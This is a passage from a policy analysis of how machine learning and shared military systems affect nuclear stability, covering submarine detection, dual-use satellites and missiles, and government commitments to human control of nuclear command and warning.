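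An attacker also has to find all the submarines at once. If four are at sea and it has a 90% chance of locating each, independently of the others, it finds all four 66% of the time. In the other 34%, at least one survives, and a single US missile submarine can carry 20 missiles. If the chance of locating each submarine is 50%, the attacker finds all four 6% of the time.

Small submarine forces are more exposed. Britain often has only one missile submarine on patrol, so an adversary with a 90% chance of finding that submarine has a 90% chance of finding the whole deployed force. China's submarines have to pass through straits between islands to reach the open Pacific, and sensors there have far less water to cover. Better processing of sensor data could help find submarines in those straits well before it could reliably find them in the deep ocean. Fear of a breakthrough could do harm even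 sooner, because a government that wrongly believes its submarines can be found may prepare to launch on warning.

### Shared satellites, radars and networks

The same satellites often serve conventional and nuclear missions. In January 2020, US missile-warning satellites detected Iranian missiles fired at bases in Iraq. Because these satellites can detect conventional missiles, an enemy has a good reason to attack them even in a purely conventional war. But destroying them would also make it harder for the United States to detect a nuclear launch, and US leaders might conclude that a nuclear launch was coming.

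The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that the Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear and conventional command networks creates this risk in software as well. A cyberattack aimed at disrupting conventional operations could look like an attempt to disable the nuclear arsenal. The association adds that a configuration error in software meant mainly for conventional forces could affect nuclear weapons.

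In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that is part of Russia's nuclear-warning network. Russian policy at the time listed attacks that would undermine its nuclear response among the possible grounds for nuclear use, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. This is evidence that one such attack need not lead to disaster, but it is weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had no reason to expect a disarming strike to follow.

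Missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, such as China's DF-26, can cause the same confusion. Suppose China has 100 DF-26 launchers, 20 of them with nuclear warheads, and an enemy uses image recognition to find and destroy 60 without knowing which ones are nuclear. On average, it would destroy 12 of the 20 nuclear launchers. The attacker may only have wanted to protect its aircraft carriers, but Chinese leaders would have lost most of these nuclear missiles and might decide to use the rest.

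Machine learning makes this problem worse by speeding up the search for launchers. It also gives conventional forces more uses for shared satellite data, which makes the satellites more valuable targets. Target-list software could warn staff about a target's nuclear role, but only if someone has recorded that role.

### Promises to keep people in control

Governments have made several promises about human control of nuclear weapons, but they cover different functions.

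| Commitment | What people are to control | Does it cover warning? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and British policy | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Probably | None |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None |
| US defence law for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | No | Statement of policy |
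| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | NC3 systems as a whole | Yes | None |
| China–Russia–US declaration, November 2026 | Nothing about AI | No | None |

The United States adopted wording close to the French and British policy in its 2022 nuclear posture review. SIPRI notes that it is harder to tell whether the US position has changed because there was no official review in 2025. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. Russia doesn't appear to have made a comparable pledge.

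The US defence law passed in December 2024 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. A 2023 bill would have gone further by banning federal funding for autonomous nuclear launches, but Congress did not pass it.

#### Votes and talks since 2025

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and urged nuclear powers to publish their policies on this. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against and China abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international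 studies in Singapore.

These votes don't mean that the governments want machines to launch missiles, since Britain and France opposed a text that quotes their own policy with approval. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States objected to a companion resolution as a step towards global governance of AI, which may also explain its vote on this one.

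Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty discussed human control of NC3 at their review conference in spring 2026. Sethi and Samudra (2026) write that proposals for such control at first had "unusually broad support". According to InDepthNews, only Russia had opposed the wording in earlier drafts, and the final draft left it out. The conference then failed to agree on any document, largely because of a dispute over Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

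In October, India told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Agreement looked more likely the following month. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* cites a South China Morning Post report that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command before a summit in Shenzhen, though Russia was more cautious about formal restrictions.

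The declaration that followed on 19 November does not mention AI. In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) notes that they set no date for it. In early December, 75 countries that have no nuclear weapons and are committed to abolishing them urged the nuclear powers to keep theirs under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

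#### A human decision based on a machine's warning

If a learned model reports 200 incoming missiles with 95% confidence, and a president with seven minutes left to decide orders a launch, the order complies with the US–China statement because a person made the decision. This is true even if the missiles don't exist. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) finds that existing initiatives have focused on human control of nuclear decisions, and that no dedicated framework covers the other ways AI could affect nuclear weapons.

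A more useful promise would cover the warning itself. Governments could require two independent kinds of sensor to agree before an alarm reaches a leader, and require staff to tell the leader which conclusions came from a machine-learning model. They could also test their warning crews with planted false alarms, in exercises isolated from the live computers. Rivals couldn't easily verify any of this, but each government would have its own reasons to comply, since believing a false alarm would endanger its own country.

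A government could also decide never to launch on warning alone. It would wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating, so a false alarm from any sensor or model could not start a war by itself. The main objection is that it could lose the missiles in its silos, and perhaps its leaders, while it waited. A country can bear that risk if it has several submarines safely at sea and officers able to pass on a valid order, but the risk is much greater if it doubts its submarines can stay hidden.
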